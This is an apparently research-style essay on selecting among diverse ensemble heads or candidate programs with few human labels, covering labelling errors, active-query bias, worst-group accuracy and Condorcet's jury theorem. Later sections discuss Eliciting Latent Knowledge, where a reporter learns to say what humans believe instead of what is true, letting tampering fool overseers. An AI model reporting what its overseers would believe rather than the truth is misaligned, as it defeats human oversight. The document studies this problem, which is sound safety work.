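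In one task, the program had to return the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. One such mistake removes the correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a test when they are unsure. The result doesn't show whether people would have noticed the mistake if TiCoder had proposed 3.

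Seeing the alternatives is less useful when people cannot tell how they differ. *HiLDe* (2025) studied programmers who chose among alternatives while a language model wrote code. With a simpler tool that gave no explanations, several participants found the alternatives too similar or had trouble seeing what had changed.

Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, state the difference as a multiple-choice question. Suppose Alice gives their tool, Socrates, a photograph in which every face except hers is blurred. She may want a program that leaves her face clear, but in this photograph she is also the only person smiling and the only one with blonde hair. Socrates describes an imaginary photograph in which these features belong to different people and asks whose faces should stay clear. Each answer matches a group of candidate programs.

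Socrates looks for questions that are simple to read and that remove many programs whatever the answer is. If H is the set of candidates and Hᵢ is the group that matches answer i, the share that a question is sure to remove is:

1 − maxᵢ |Hᵢ| / |H|

With four equal groups, every answer removes 75% of the candidates, so five such questions can reduce 1,000 candidates to one.

Eighteen computer science students answered these questions. They also labelled examples chosen by older methods, working out the correct output for each input.

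| Task | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, labelling examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Restructuring nested data | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Editing images | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Searching for images | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| All tasks | 88.5% | 64.1% |

The students spent about the same time on both kinds of question. On the image tasks, many of their labelling mistakes came from overlooking or misidentifying objects in crowded photographs. Labelling a picture as a waterbird or a landbird is much simpler, so the gap would probably be smaller for the bird example.

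Even 88.5% accuracy is not high when each mistake removes the intended program. If mistakes are independent, a person answers five multiple-choice questions in a row correctly 54% of the time, and five labelling questions 11% of the time. Repeating questions in different forms, or keeping a probability for each candidate as Model Selector does, would make a single mistake less damaging.

Barnaby and colleagues also ran 157 tasks with a simulated user who never made a mistake. Socrates found the intended program every time, while the older methods found it in 76–86% of tasks. Most of their failures occurred because the remaining programs gave the same output on every input in a fixed pool but different outputs on other inputs. Socrates avoids this by analysing the programs' code to find where their outputs differ. A neural network has no readable conditions to analyse, so a developer would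 first have to describe each head's rule by studying its behaviour. If the description is wrong, a person can answer the question correctly and still select the wrong head.

### Differences that people can see

People can most easily tell heads apart when the heads use separate parts of the input that have familiar names, such as an animal and the snow behind it. Heat maps then show which part each head uses, and pictures that combine the parts in unusual ways show how its output changes.

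Heat maps are much less useful when both rules use the same region. Colin and colleagues repeated their experiment with a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six kinds of heat map helped people predict its outputs. In the last round, people were right 54.1% of the time after studying Grad-CAM maps and 58.8% without maps. The maps highlighted similar-looking parts of both animals. Colin and colleagues suggest that such a map shows which region a network uses but not which feature of that region. If it highlights a fox's ear, for example, the network could be using the ear's shape or its width.

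The same difficulty arises with chest X-rays, because doctors place the drain in the space around the collapsed lung. A heat map centred there could come from either a head that detects the disease or one that detects the drain. Comparing patients with and without a drain would be more informative. A heat map also cannot separate an animal's colour from its shape, which occupy the same pixels, or race from gender in photographs of faces, where their visible signs overlap. Sorted pictures can reveal which attribute a head uses if that attribute has a strong influence.

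Some features are hard to see. Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on a slight blur in the background. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed this, and neither did TCAV, even when the researchers tested for blur specifically. A person comparing sorted pictures could also overlook the blur, since few people would think to check how sharp the background is.

Finally, a person may learn what a head does without knowing whether that is the intended rule. Colin and colleagues had people without botanical training study a network that distinguished two families of leaves. After studying one kind of heat map, they predicted its outputs with 86.3% accuracy, compared with 78.6% without maps. But if one head used the veins of a leaf and another used its edge, these people would still need a botanist, or correct labels for leaves on which the heads disagreed, to choose between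 the heads.

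## What makes the selection pick the wrong head?

A developer can pick the wrong head even when every picture is easy for people to judge. The worse head may score better on the labels by luck, because of careless labelling mistakes, or because the labelled pictures are unusual. The developer may also compare the heads by the wrong measure. If every head mixes the intended rule with another one, even the best head will perform poorly.

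### Bad luck with few labels

In the bird example, choosing a head using three labels on randomly drawn disputed pictures gives the background head 2.8% of the time. If the better head were right on only 60% of disputed pictures, the same procedure would give the worse head 35% of the time, but the mistake would lower accuracy much less. The table shows the chance of a wrong choice multiplied by the accuracy lost, for heads that disagree on half the pool.

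| Better head right on disputed pictures | Gap Δ | Chance of a wrong choice | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 points | 2.8% | 1.1 points |
| 80% | 30 points | 10.4% | 3.1 points |
| 70% | 20 points | 21.6% | 4.3 points |
| 60% | 10 points | 35.2% | 3.5 points |
| 55% | 5 points | 42.5% | 2.1 points |

The average loss is largest when the better head is right on about 70% of disputed pictures. Wrong choices are rare when the gap between the heads is much larger, and they do little harm when it is much smaller.

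Kay and colleagues measured such losses as regret, the difference in accuracy between the best candidate model and the chosen one. When they chose models using randomly drawn labels, regret over the first 100 labels averaged 2.4 percentage points across all 26 tasks, and ranged from 1.4 to 4.1 points depending on the task. Each task had at least nine candidates, so there were more chances for a weaker one to be chosen by luck than there would be with two heads.

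Luck also inflates the winning head's score. Suppose ten heads are each right on 70% of disputed pictures and make unrelated mistakes. After 16 labels, the highest score will be about 14 on average, which would suggest an accuracy of 87%. A developer can reduce wrong choices by labelling until one head has a clear lead, but needs fresh labels to measure that head's accuracy.

### Random labelling mistakes

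Suppose people give the wrong one of two labels on a random share e of pictures. The bird head matches the recorded label on a disputed picture if both are right or both are wrong:

P(match) = 0.9(1 − e) + 0.1e = 0.9 − 0.8e

The background head matches the label on all the other disputed pictures, so the bird head's lead there falls from 0.8 to 0.8(1 − 2e). When there are two possible labels, mistakes multiply the gap between any two heads by the same factor, 1 − 2e. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so mistakes multiply that number by about 1/(1 − 2e)². The last two columns of the table give the number of labels needed for a 95% chance of choosing the bird head.

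| Share of wrong labels | Bird head matches labels | DivDis formula, random labels | Direct calculation, disputed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 55 | 3 |
| 10% | 82% | 86 | 5 |
| 20% | 74% | 153 | 11 |
| 30% | 66% | 343 | 25 |
| 40% | 58% | 1,370 | about 100 |

Occasional labeling mistakes do little harm, but labels from people who are nearly guessing are almost useless. At 50% accuracy, the labels contain no information about the heads. Mistakes on pictures where the heads agree don't affect the ranking.

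Wrong labels also make stopping rules less reliable. Labelling until one head leads by two correct answers selects the bird head 98.8% of the time with perfect labels, but 95.4% of the time if one label in ten is wrong. Requiring a lead of three raises this to 99.0% and takes 4.6 labels on average. Model Selector can account for wrong labels through its assumed error rate ε. For the bird head with 10% wrong labels, the right value is 0.18 instead of 0.1.

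With three labels available, it is better to label three different pictures once each than to have three people label the same picture and take the majority. If each person is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, labelling three pictures selects the bird head 91.4% of the time, compared with 87.8% for one picture labelled by majority. The majority label is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but repeating a label corrects people's mistakes and not the bird head's own.

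Repeated labels are still useful for estimating e. If two people each mislabel a share e of pictures, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on a share 1 − 2e(1 − e) of the pictures. If they agree on 82%, for example, e is about 10%. The developer should do this check on disputed pictures, because people may make more mistakes there than elsewhere. The check does not detect mistakes that both people make for the same reason, and extra labels do not correct them.

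Lee and colleagues treated their benchmark labels as correct. They found that 16 labels were enough to choose between two heads, but this doesn't show how many a developer would need with less careful labelling.

### Unusual pictures at the top of the list

Active querying in DivDis labels the pictures with the highest disagreement scores, which may not be typical of the pictures the heads disagree about. Suppose the heads disagree about 500 pictures in the bird pool, and the 40 with the highest scores all show long-legged birds on grass. Thirty of these are secretary birds, which are land-dwelling birds of prey, but the bird head confidently outputs "waterbird" for them. The other ten are herons, which it gets right. The bird head is also right on 440 of the remaining 460 pictures, so it is right on 90% of the disputed pictures overall. But 16 labels from the top 40 would almost always select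 the background head, because it is right about every secretary bird.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, studied the general problem. A plain average over inputs that a program picked for being informative does not, in general, estimate the average over the whole pool. They correct it by giving each label a weight:

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

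Here N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of labels, and qₘ is the probability that the m-th draw had of picking the input it picked. If every remaining input is equally likely at each draw, all the weights equal 1. When the pool is much larger than the number of labels, the weight is close to 1/(Nqₘ), so an input that had half the usual chance of selection gets a weight of about 2.

Suppose a program draws 80% of its labels from the 40 top pictures and 20% from the other 460 disputed pictures. The bird head's plain score is then 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 95.7%, or 39%, and the background head wins with 61%. The correct weights, about 0.1 for a top picture and 4.6 for any other, restore the bird head's score to 90% on average.

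The correction works only if every input that could affect the result has some chance of being selected. DivDis always takes the top m inputs, so weighting their labels can't correct for the inputs it never picks. Farquhar and colleagues suggest randomising such a rule, either by turning the scores into selection probabilities or by picking a random input with a small probability and following the original rule otherwise.

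But weights make the result noisier. With ten labels in the example above, about two would come from the 460 ordinary pictures, and those two would carry 92% of the total weight. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a uniform random sample is already unbiased, so weighted sampling is worthwhile only if the rule for picking inputs reduces the noise.

The results from Kay and colleagues are also mixed. On one task, models trained on clip art had to classify sketches. Labelling the most disputed inputs and picking the model with the most correct answers gave an average regret of 9.2 points, compared with 2.5 for labelling random inputs. Active Testing, which randomises its queries and uses the weights from Farquhar and colleagues, had an average regret of 2.8 on that task. It beat random labelling on 16 of the 26 tasks, and its highest average regret on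 any task was 4.2 points. Active Testing also picks inputs differently from the method that labels the most disputed ones, so the weights may explain only part of the difference between them.

*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) describes two opposing biases that arise when people label data to train a model. Active selection favours examples that are hard to predict, which raises the measured error, while overfitting to those examples lowers it, so the second bias can partly hide the first. In DivDis, training ends before anyone labels the target pictures, so the heads cannot overfit to those labels and nothing offsets the first bias.

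There is a simple remedy when there are two heads and two possible labels. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) gives the sampling rule that adds the least noise at each draw, which is to pick inputs with probability proportional to the size of their loss. To compare two heads, a developer can use the difference between their errors as the loss, which is 1 or −1 on every disputed picture and 0 on every other picture. The ideal rule is therefore to draw disputed pictures uniformly at random, which gives all the labels equal weight.

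Ashouritaklimi and colleagues reduce the noise further with a second model that supplies provisional labels for the whole pool. They take each measured loss and subtract a multiple of the difference between the provisional loss on that input and the average provisional loss over the pool. If the estimates based on true and provisional labels have a correlation of ρ, the best multiple cuts the variance to 1 − ρ² of its original value, or 36% when ρ is 0.8. If the multiple is fixed in advance, the estimate is correct on average even when the second model is poor. A second model that had also learned the background could therefore make the comparison noisier, but it would not bias it towards the background head. The method also produces confidence intervals, which are reliable once there are enough labels.

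Online LLM Picker, the method for choosing between language models in *Which LLM to pick?*, also randomises its queries. It is more likely to request an annotation when the models' responses disagree more and when it is less certain which model is best. If it requests an annotation with probability q, it multiplies the resulting loss by 1/q, so an annotation that had a 10% chance counts ten times. A minimum value for q keeps these multipliers from growing too large. The exception is prompts to which all the models respond identically, where q is zero, which does not affect their ranking.

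### Average accuracy and the worst group

The head with the highest average accuracy may do poorly on a small group that matters. Suppose 900 of 1,000 target pictures belong to a common group and 100 to a rare one. Head A is right on 95% of the common group and 50% of the rare group, so its average accuracy is 90.5%. Head B is right on 90% of both, so its average is 90%. Choosing by average accuracy selects head A, even if every picture is correctly labelled.

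Like head A, the best model in Kay and colleagues' toxic-comment task did well on the common category but not on the rare one. The measure also matters when developers choose a method's settings. Lee and colleagues list results for LfF, which trains a network to focus on examples that an easily learned feature gets wrong. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 78.0% with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy and 44.1% with settings chosen by average accuracy. On celebrity faces, the figures were 77.2% and 24.4%.

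Labelling only disputed pictures helps, because the heads usually disagree on pictures that break the correlation. But some kinds of disagreement can be much rarer than others. Daniels and colleagues used a set of celebrity faces in which every blond person in the labelled data was a woman and every dark-haired person was a man. In the target data, 49% of the pictures showed dark-haired women and 1% showed blond men. A hair-colour head and a gender head would disagree on both groups, but a random sample of 16 disputed pictures would contain no blond men 72% of the time.

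The heads' own predictions can fix this without group labels. With two heads and two labels, the disputed pictures fall into two sets, one where only the first head outputs "blond" and one where only the second does. The developer can label eight random pictures from each set and compare the heads by their lower score across the sets, adding some pictures on which the heads agree in case the worst group is there. Eight pictures give only a rough score, though. If a head is right on 80% of a group, its score will typically be off by about 14 percentage points.

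### Heads that blend two rules

So far, one head has followed the bird and the other the background, but training can also produce two heads that each follow the bird on some pictures and the background on others. Selection then picks the better of the two, which still follows the background on some pictures.

Benoit and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple case. The inputs are points in a square, the intended rule separates left from right, and the unintended rule separates top from bottom. The labelled points lie only in the top-left and bottom-right quarters, where both rules give the same labels. Suppose the unlabelled points all lie in the other two quarters, where the rules always disagree, and the first head has learned the unintended rule.

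DivDis then trains a second head that disagrees with the first on half the unlabelled points. The intended rule disagrees with the first head on all of them, so DivDis does not find it and learns the diagonal boundary halfway between the two rules. Over the whole square, the first head is right on 50% of points and the diagonal head on 75%. Choosing between them with labels would correctly select the diagonal head, even though it is not the intended rule. D-BAT, a similar method that trains heads to disagree on every unlabelled input, would find the intended rule here, but it does badly when the two rules disagree on only half the inputs.

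ACE may be less prone to blending, because confident disagreement pushes the boundary between labels into regions with few pictures. Daniels and colleagues expect this to favour clean rules over mixtures if the pictures form a separate cluster for each combination of features, such as ducks on grass and ducks on water. DivDis has no training term that pushes the boundary in this way.

To detect a blend, the developer needs to check how often the winner is right, not just whether it wins. Suppose one head is right on 70% of disputed pictures and the other on 30%. The first will win easily with enough labels, but it will get only about 14 of 20 randomly drawn disputed pictures right, whereas the bird head would get about 18. The blended head will get 18 or more right only 3.5% of the time. Three labels may be enough to choose a head, but it takes about 20 to see whether that head is any good.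 If it isn't, more labels won't improve the choice, and the developer has to retrain the ensemble with a different network or different unlabelled pictures.

### A third feature

The heads may also disagree over a feature that nobody considered. Daniels and colleagues describe this as a basic limitation of ACE, since heads can disagree over unrelated features as long as every head fits the source data. An unrelated feature may happen to match the correct labels on the few pictures that people label.

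Suppose an ensemble has 100 heads. One follows the bird, and the other 99 follow features unrelated to birds, such as brightness or the tilt of the horizon. Each of the 99 is right on half the pictures. If their answers are independent, the chance that at least one of them is right on all the labelled pictures is 99.8% with four labels, 32% with eight and 0.15% with 16. If the bird head is right on 90% of the pictures, it has only a 43% chance of getting the first eight all right.

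Pictures from the same source make such coincidences more likely. If 16 pictures come from four outings, and each outing produced one kind of bird in one kind of light, a brightness head gets a perfect score if brightness happens to match the label on all four outings, rather than on 16 separate pictures. The chance of that is one in 16 rather than one in 65,536. A developer can guard against this by labelling pictures from many places and days, and by testing the chosen head on pictures from a place not used in the selection. To check for brightness in particular, the developer can change the brightness of a few pictures and see whether the head's output changes.

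A third rule can also keep the ensemble from learning the intended one before anyone labels a target picture. Benoit and colleagues built a training set from small photographs in which three rules always gave the same label. One was the intended rule, one was easy for a simple fully connected network to learn, and one was easy for ResNet-18, a standard image network. They trained D-BAT with two heads and changed only the unlabelled photographs. Switching from one unlabelled set to another lowered the simple network's accuracy from 89.2% to 55.4% and raised ResNet-18's from 56.7% to 77.0%. Each network did badly when the intended rule was unrelated to that network's easy rule on the unlabelled photographs, because disagreeing with the easy rule then did not lead to the intended one.

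### What oracle selection hides

The share of mistakes that a chosen head makes has two parts:

1 − A(chosen) = [1 − A(best)] + [A(best) − A(chosen)]

A is accuracy on the target data. The first bracket is the error of the best head in the ensemble, and the second is the regret from choosing a different one. Oracle selection sets the second bracket to zero. Papers that use it measure how good the ensemble is, but not how often a person with a few labels would pick the wrong head.

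Benoit and colleagues used oracle selection because no choice of head can make up for a rule that none of the heads learned. Even with this selection, the better D-BAT head from their second-best network had a worst-group accuracy of only 57.1% on Waterbirds-CC. Lee and colleagues also used oracle selection in one test where each image combined four small pictures that all predicted the label. For each picture, they reported the highest accuracy of any head. With four heads, this was 99.4% for the handwritten digit but only 53.4% for the photograph of an object, well below the upper bound of 68.7%. If the photograph had been the intended feature, even perfect selection would have picked a head barely better than guessing.

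Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on the original Waterbirds data and used test labels to choose the bird head. The number after ACE in the table is the minimum share of target pictures on which it assumes the rules differ. In the last column, the second head was trained with correct background labels instead of bird labels.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy with background labels |
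|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8% | 70.9% | 75.6% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% | 66.9% |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9% | 53.9% | 54.3% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% | 50.3% |
| Standard training | 84.7% | 51.1% | – |

ACE 0.5, the best setting that used only bird labels, misclassified 29.1% of the worst group. Better selection could not have prevented these mistakes, because the choice of head was already perfect. Background labels raised its worst-group accuracy from 70.9% to 75.6%, but the higher figure varied by about seven points between runs, so the improvement is uncertain.

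By a rough calculation, the quality of the ACE 0.5 ensemble affects accuracy far more than the choice of head. The other head identified the background correctly in 90.7% of pictures. If its mistakes are spread evenly and half the pictures are mismatched, it would be right about the bird only half the time, so picking it would lower accuracy by about 43 percentage points. Three correct labels on random disputed pictures would lead to that mistake about 1.5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.6 points. The bird head's own errors lower accuracy by 7.2 points. Noisy labels or unusual pictures could make the choice much less reliable.

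In the main DivDis results, Lee and colleagues did use 16 labels to select a head, but under favourable conditions, with only two heads and labels they took as correct. Research on choosing among finished models separates the two kinds of error more clearly. Regret, as Kay and colleagues measure it, is the second bracket alone, the gap between the chosen model and the best candidate, so it doesn't rise just because the candidates are poor. *Which LLM to pick?* also measures how often a method identifies the true best model. When the models that Online LLM Picker had chosen so far were used to answer the unannotated prompts, regret was up to 2.51 times lower than with competing methods. But both papers used ready-made models as candidates, and an ensemble trained to disagree may have quite different gaps between its heads.

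## Does human choice still work when the heads differ only on inputs that are hard to judge?

Random labelling mistakes slow down the choice between heads, but with enough labels the better head still wins. Mistakes biased towards the wrong head can make it win. This danger is greatest when the heads disagree only about inputs that people find hard to judge. A person faced with such an input may guess, decline to answer, or be confidently wrong in a consistent direction, and each response affects the choice differently.

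### Guessing, skipping and being misled

Suppose two thirds of the 500 disputed bird pictures are so murky that people can make out the scenery but not the bird. On the clear third, people label correctly, and the bird head is right 90% of the time. Which head gets selected depends on how people treat the murky pictures.

If people guess on the murky pictures, each of those labels has an even chance of matching either head, so a label on a randomly drawn disputed picture matches the bird head with probability 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.5, or 63%. If they skip the murky pictures, this probability is 90%, because only clear pictures receive labels. But they may judge by the scenery and label every murky bird over water "waterbird". If their labels on the murky pictures always match the background head, the probability falls to 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0, or 30%.

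The table shows how often a developer who keeps the head that matches most labels ends up with the bird head.

| On murky pictures, people | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 15 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| Guess | 63.3% | 69.5% | 73.8% | 85.8% |
| Follow the scenery | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 5.0% |

If people guess when they can't judge a picture, they can still choose the bird head, but they need about 37 labels for a 95% chance of doing so. If they skip those pictures instead, three labels are enough, and they need to look at nine pictures on average to produce them. A developer should therefore let people answer "can't tell".

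When people skip murky pictures, their labels compare the heads only on clear ones. If the heads disagreed only on murky pictures, people would skip every picture that could distinguish them, and the developer would have to choose a head at random. The developer would at least know that the labels had not settled the question.

People often answer even when they have no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content received ratings across the entire scale in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. The paper suggests asking for the same ratings twice to find the items on which people are inconsistent. This would reveal when people are guessing, but not when they make the same mistake both times.

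### Why more labels can make the choice worse

Let q be the chance that a label on a disputed input sides with the intended head. With an odd number of labels m, the chance of choosing that head is:

P(intended head) = Σ C(m, k) qᵏ(1 − q)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than m/2

C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the m labels. For q = 0.3 and three labels, the sum is 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 21.6%.

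The French mathematician Condorcet studied the same sum in 1785, with voters in place of labels. His jury theorem concerns a vote between two options in which each voter is independently right more than half the time. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that the majority in such a vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. Condorcet used the theorem to argue for letting more people take part in decisions, according to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020).

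The theorem also implies that if each label matches the intended head less than half the time, the chance of choosing that head falls towards zero as labels accumulate. At q = 0.4, the chance is 35.2% after three labels and 21.3% after 15. At q = 0.5, labels make no difference. In the bird example, q drops below 0.5 once people judge by the scenery on more than 44% of the disputed pictures.

Waiting for a larger lead also makes matters worse. If q = 0.3 and the developer labels until one head leads by two, the bird head wins 15.5% of the time. If the developer waits for a lead of five, it wins 1.4% of the time.

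The developer can't detect this problem from the labels alone. Suppose 11 of 15 labels match the background head. That result is equally likely if the background head is the intended one and labels match it 70% of the time, or if the bird head is the intended one and labels match it 30% of the time. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs outside information, such as an ornithologist's answers for some of the murky pictures.

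Without such information, doubt about the labellers limits how sure the developer can be. If there is an 80% chance that labels lean the right way and a 20% chance that they lean equally far the wrong way, no number of labels can make the developer more than 80% sure of having the right head.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which every label on a disputed input is wrong. In the example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of cameras, sensors and machinery.

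One network, the predictor, takes the camera's current view and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then searches for action sequences whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place.

To predict that video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. Developers could try to extract it by adding a second head, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on simple cases where they can tell what happened.

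Two very different reporters would fit those cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and outputs its location. The human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions, and outputs what a person who saw them would believe.

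| What happens | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | safe | safe | safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | stolen | stolen | stolen |
| A thief takes it and the camera still shows it | safe | stolen | safe |

The two reporters disagree only in the last row, where the person's label is wrong. The human simulator always gives the same answer as the person, so if the direct translator disagrees with it and is right, the person must be wrong. In the earlier formula, q is therefore zero, and labels on disputed inputs select the human simulator no matter how many are collected.

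Christiano and colleagues' reasoning about training a single reporter also applies to choosing between two trained heads. Active querying then becomes harmful because it picks the inputs on which people are fooled, so one label is enough to select the wrong head. Random querying does less damage because it mostly misses those inputs. If the heads disagree on 1% of inputs, 16 randomly chosen inputs will include no disputed ones 85% of the time. The heads are then tied, and if a coin toss decides between them, the direct translator wins about 43% of the time overall.

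Correct labels on other inputs cannot make up for a single wrong one, because both reporters match the correct labels. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates this with a trainer who gives an AI system a long list of true and false answers and marks one wrongly. The rule "tell the truth" fails on that item, while the rule "say what the trainer thinks is true" fits the whole list. If the trainer makes no mistakes, both rules fit equally well.

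### What the argument assumes about people

The human simulator in the diamond example predicts every label perfectly, which no head could do with real people because they disagree with one another. But a head that outputs the most common human answer would be nearly as dangerous. When there are two possible answers, at least half of people give the more common one, so q is at most 50% on any input where this head and the direct translator disagree. If 40% of people judge each of these inputs correctly, 15 labels select the direct translator only 21.3% of the time.

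The argument also assumes that the labeller knows no more than the person being simulated. Christiano and colleagues consider avoiding this assumption by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks three others and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The operator knows about the tampering, so they label the result correctly where the observer would have been wrong.

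If the ensemble contained only a direct translator and a simulator of ordinary observers, the operator's labels would select the direct translator. But training might produce a reporter that checks for all one hundred weaknesses. That reporter would match the operator's labels but still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. The operator's labels therefore reduce, but do not eliminate, the inputs on which people are fooled.

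A third assumption is that people give an answer even when they are unsure. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising a reporter only when a person is confident that its answer is worse than an alternative. Someone who cannot tell whether the camera is working would then express no preference, and that input would count for neither reporter. Only confident mistakes would favour the human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues think people might keep these as rare as one in a billion if they take enough care.

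But selection depends more on how often labels are wrong on disputed inputs than on how often they are wrong overall. If only one label is on a disputed input and it is a confident mistake, the labels will select the human simulator, even if the other million are correct.

A few mistakes do less harm if the developer has another reason to favour the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues make this point about training methods that are naturally biased towards honest reporters. The same holds for the probabilities in Model Selector. Suppose the developer initially thinks the direct translator is 1,000 times as likely as the human simulator to be the intended head. With an assumed error rate of 0.1, each mistaken label divides those odds by nine. The direct translator is still slightly ahead after three mistakes, at about 1.4 to 1, but a fourth puts the human simulator ahead.

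### What the argument assumes about the heads

The wrong head may not resemble human judgement at all. Suppose it outputs "safe" whenever there is something bright on the pedestal. It would wrongly output "safe" for a fake diamond, which would also fool people, and for a lamp, which people would recognise. If 70% of the disputed inputs show lamps and 30% show convincing fakes, and the direct translator is always right, then q is 70% and 15 labels select the direct translator 95% of the time.

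If an ensemble contained all three heads, labels on the lamp pictures would rule out the brightness head but would not distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Human labels can therefore rule out many bad heads even if they cannot identify the intended one.

It is also uncertain whether an ensemble would contain a direct translator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that the necessary information often exists inside language models. For example, models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found patterns in their internal activity that track whether statements are true. This makes a direct translator more plausible but doesn't show that training would produce one. As Benoit and colleagues found with image classifiers, the rules an ensemble learns depend heavily on the network.

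How often the two reporters disagree also matters. If tampering is rare, DivDis is unlikely to produce both reporters, because it favours heads that disagree on about half of the target data. ACE is better suited to this case because it can look for rarer disagreements.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that keep working however capable AI systems become. They do not estimate how likely such failures are, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training on entirely correct labels. Their argument therefore shows that human labels cannot guarantee the right choice, but not that they usually lead to the wrong one.

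The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a contest for solutions to this difficulty, which drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Most of the proposals explored approaches that the Center had already considered, and the results group them by counterexample.

### How well people judge hard questions

Experiments with difficult questions can show whether people's mistakes lean in one direction. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They wanted the questions to be hard and to leave people unsure. Ninety undergraduates answered them without help and were right 47% of the time. Their average confidence was 64 on a scale from 0 to 100.

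The results for individual questions show that the students were not just guessing, even though their average accuracy was 47%. If all 90 had guessed, about half of the questions would have had accuracies between 46% and 54%. Instead, the middle half ranged from 38% to 58%, and the extremes were 19% and 88%. On many questions, students must have shared an intuition, which was right on some questions and wrong on others.

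Fifteen labels on randomly drawn questions would select an always-correct head about 41% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Fifteen answers to the question that people answered with 19% accuracy would select it 0.3% of the time. A human simulator and a direct translator would disagree on exactly the questions that most people get wrong, so average accuracy over all questions overstates how safe human labels are.

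Counting only confident answers would not have removed these mistakes. In their first main experiment, Jones and colleagues picked, for each of 123 participants, the two questions the person had got right with the most confidence and the two they had got wrong with the most confidence. Average confidence across the four was 91 out of 100. Since confidence in the right answers could not exceed 100, average confidence in the wrong ones must have been at least 82.

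Shared, confident mistakes are easy to find, even on questions short enough for a student to answer in a survey. But these questions were deliberately tricky, so we can't use them to estimate how often people would be misled on the disputed inputs of a real ensemble.

People did somewhat better on specialist questions. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people recruited online about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered one two-choice question on each subject before consulting an AI system. These answers were right 55% of the time overall, and 60% of the time when people said they were doing more than guessing.

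Labels that are 55% accurate are only slightly better than chance, so it would take about 270 of them to have a 95% chance of selecting a head that is always right. At 60% accuracy, it would take only about 67. If guesses are right half the time and leaving them out raises accuracy from 55% to 60%, then about half of the answers must have been guesses. People would therefore have to look at about 134 questions to give 67 answers that were not guesses, which is still only about half as many questions as the 270 needed at 55% accuracy.

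Recchia and colleagues also tested people who had more time. Ten people answered 48 such questions using web searches but no AI, and spent about 20 minutes on each. They were right 73% of the time, which would reduce the number of labels needed to about a dozen. But the best two scored 90% and 88% and the worst two 50% and 58%, so with only one labeller, the result would depend heavily on who it was.

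More research can reinforce a mistake. In the main part of the same study, 106 people saw an AI system's answer before they searched the web, knowing that such answers were usually but not always correct. After their research they were more confident in the AI's answer on average, even when it was wrong. This included people who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. If labellers share a first impression that matches the wrong head, giving them more time to check could strengthen it.

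Experts can often recognise errors in their own field. *EduPanel* (2026) tested this with a system that evaluates teaching videos. Experts rated how far they agreed with its outputs, some of which contained planted errors. A planted error received a lower rating than a correct output 77% of the time. If experts compared the outputs of two heads this reliably, and one head was always right, a majority vote over three independent comparisons would select it 87% of the time. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes of a head that has learned to match human judgement.

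Even experts have no reliable answer to some questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of how much an experiment on one AI system reveals about whether another is scheming. Many proposals for supervising capable AI systems divide a hard task into smaller ones and assume that a person can judge each one correctly. According to the paper, experts will probably still disagree about some of the smaller tasks.

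### Where image benchmarks stand

We can learn little about this problem from the usual tests of diverse ensembles, because people can easily judge the inputs on which the heads disagree. Almost anyone can see that a picture shows a truck and not a car, whatever digit appears beside it, or that a face is smiling although the text across it reads "SAD". On Waterbirds, the labeller only has to ignore the background. For these tasks, q is close to the accuracy of the intended head, and the labels favour that head.

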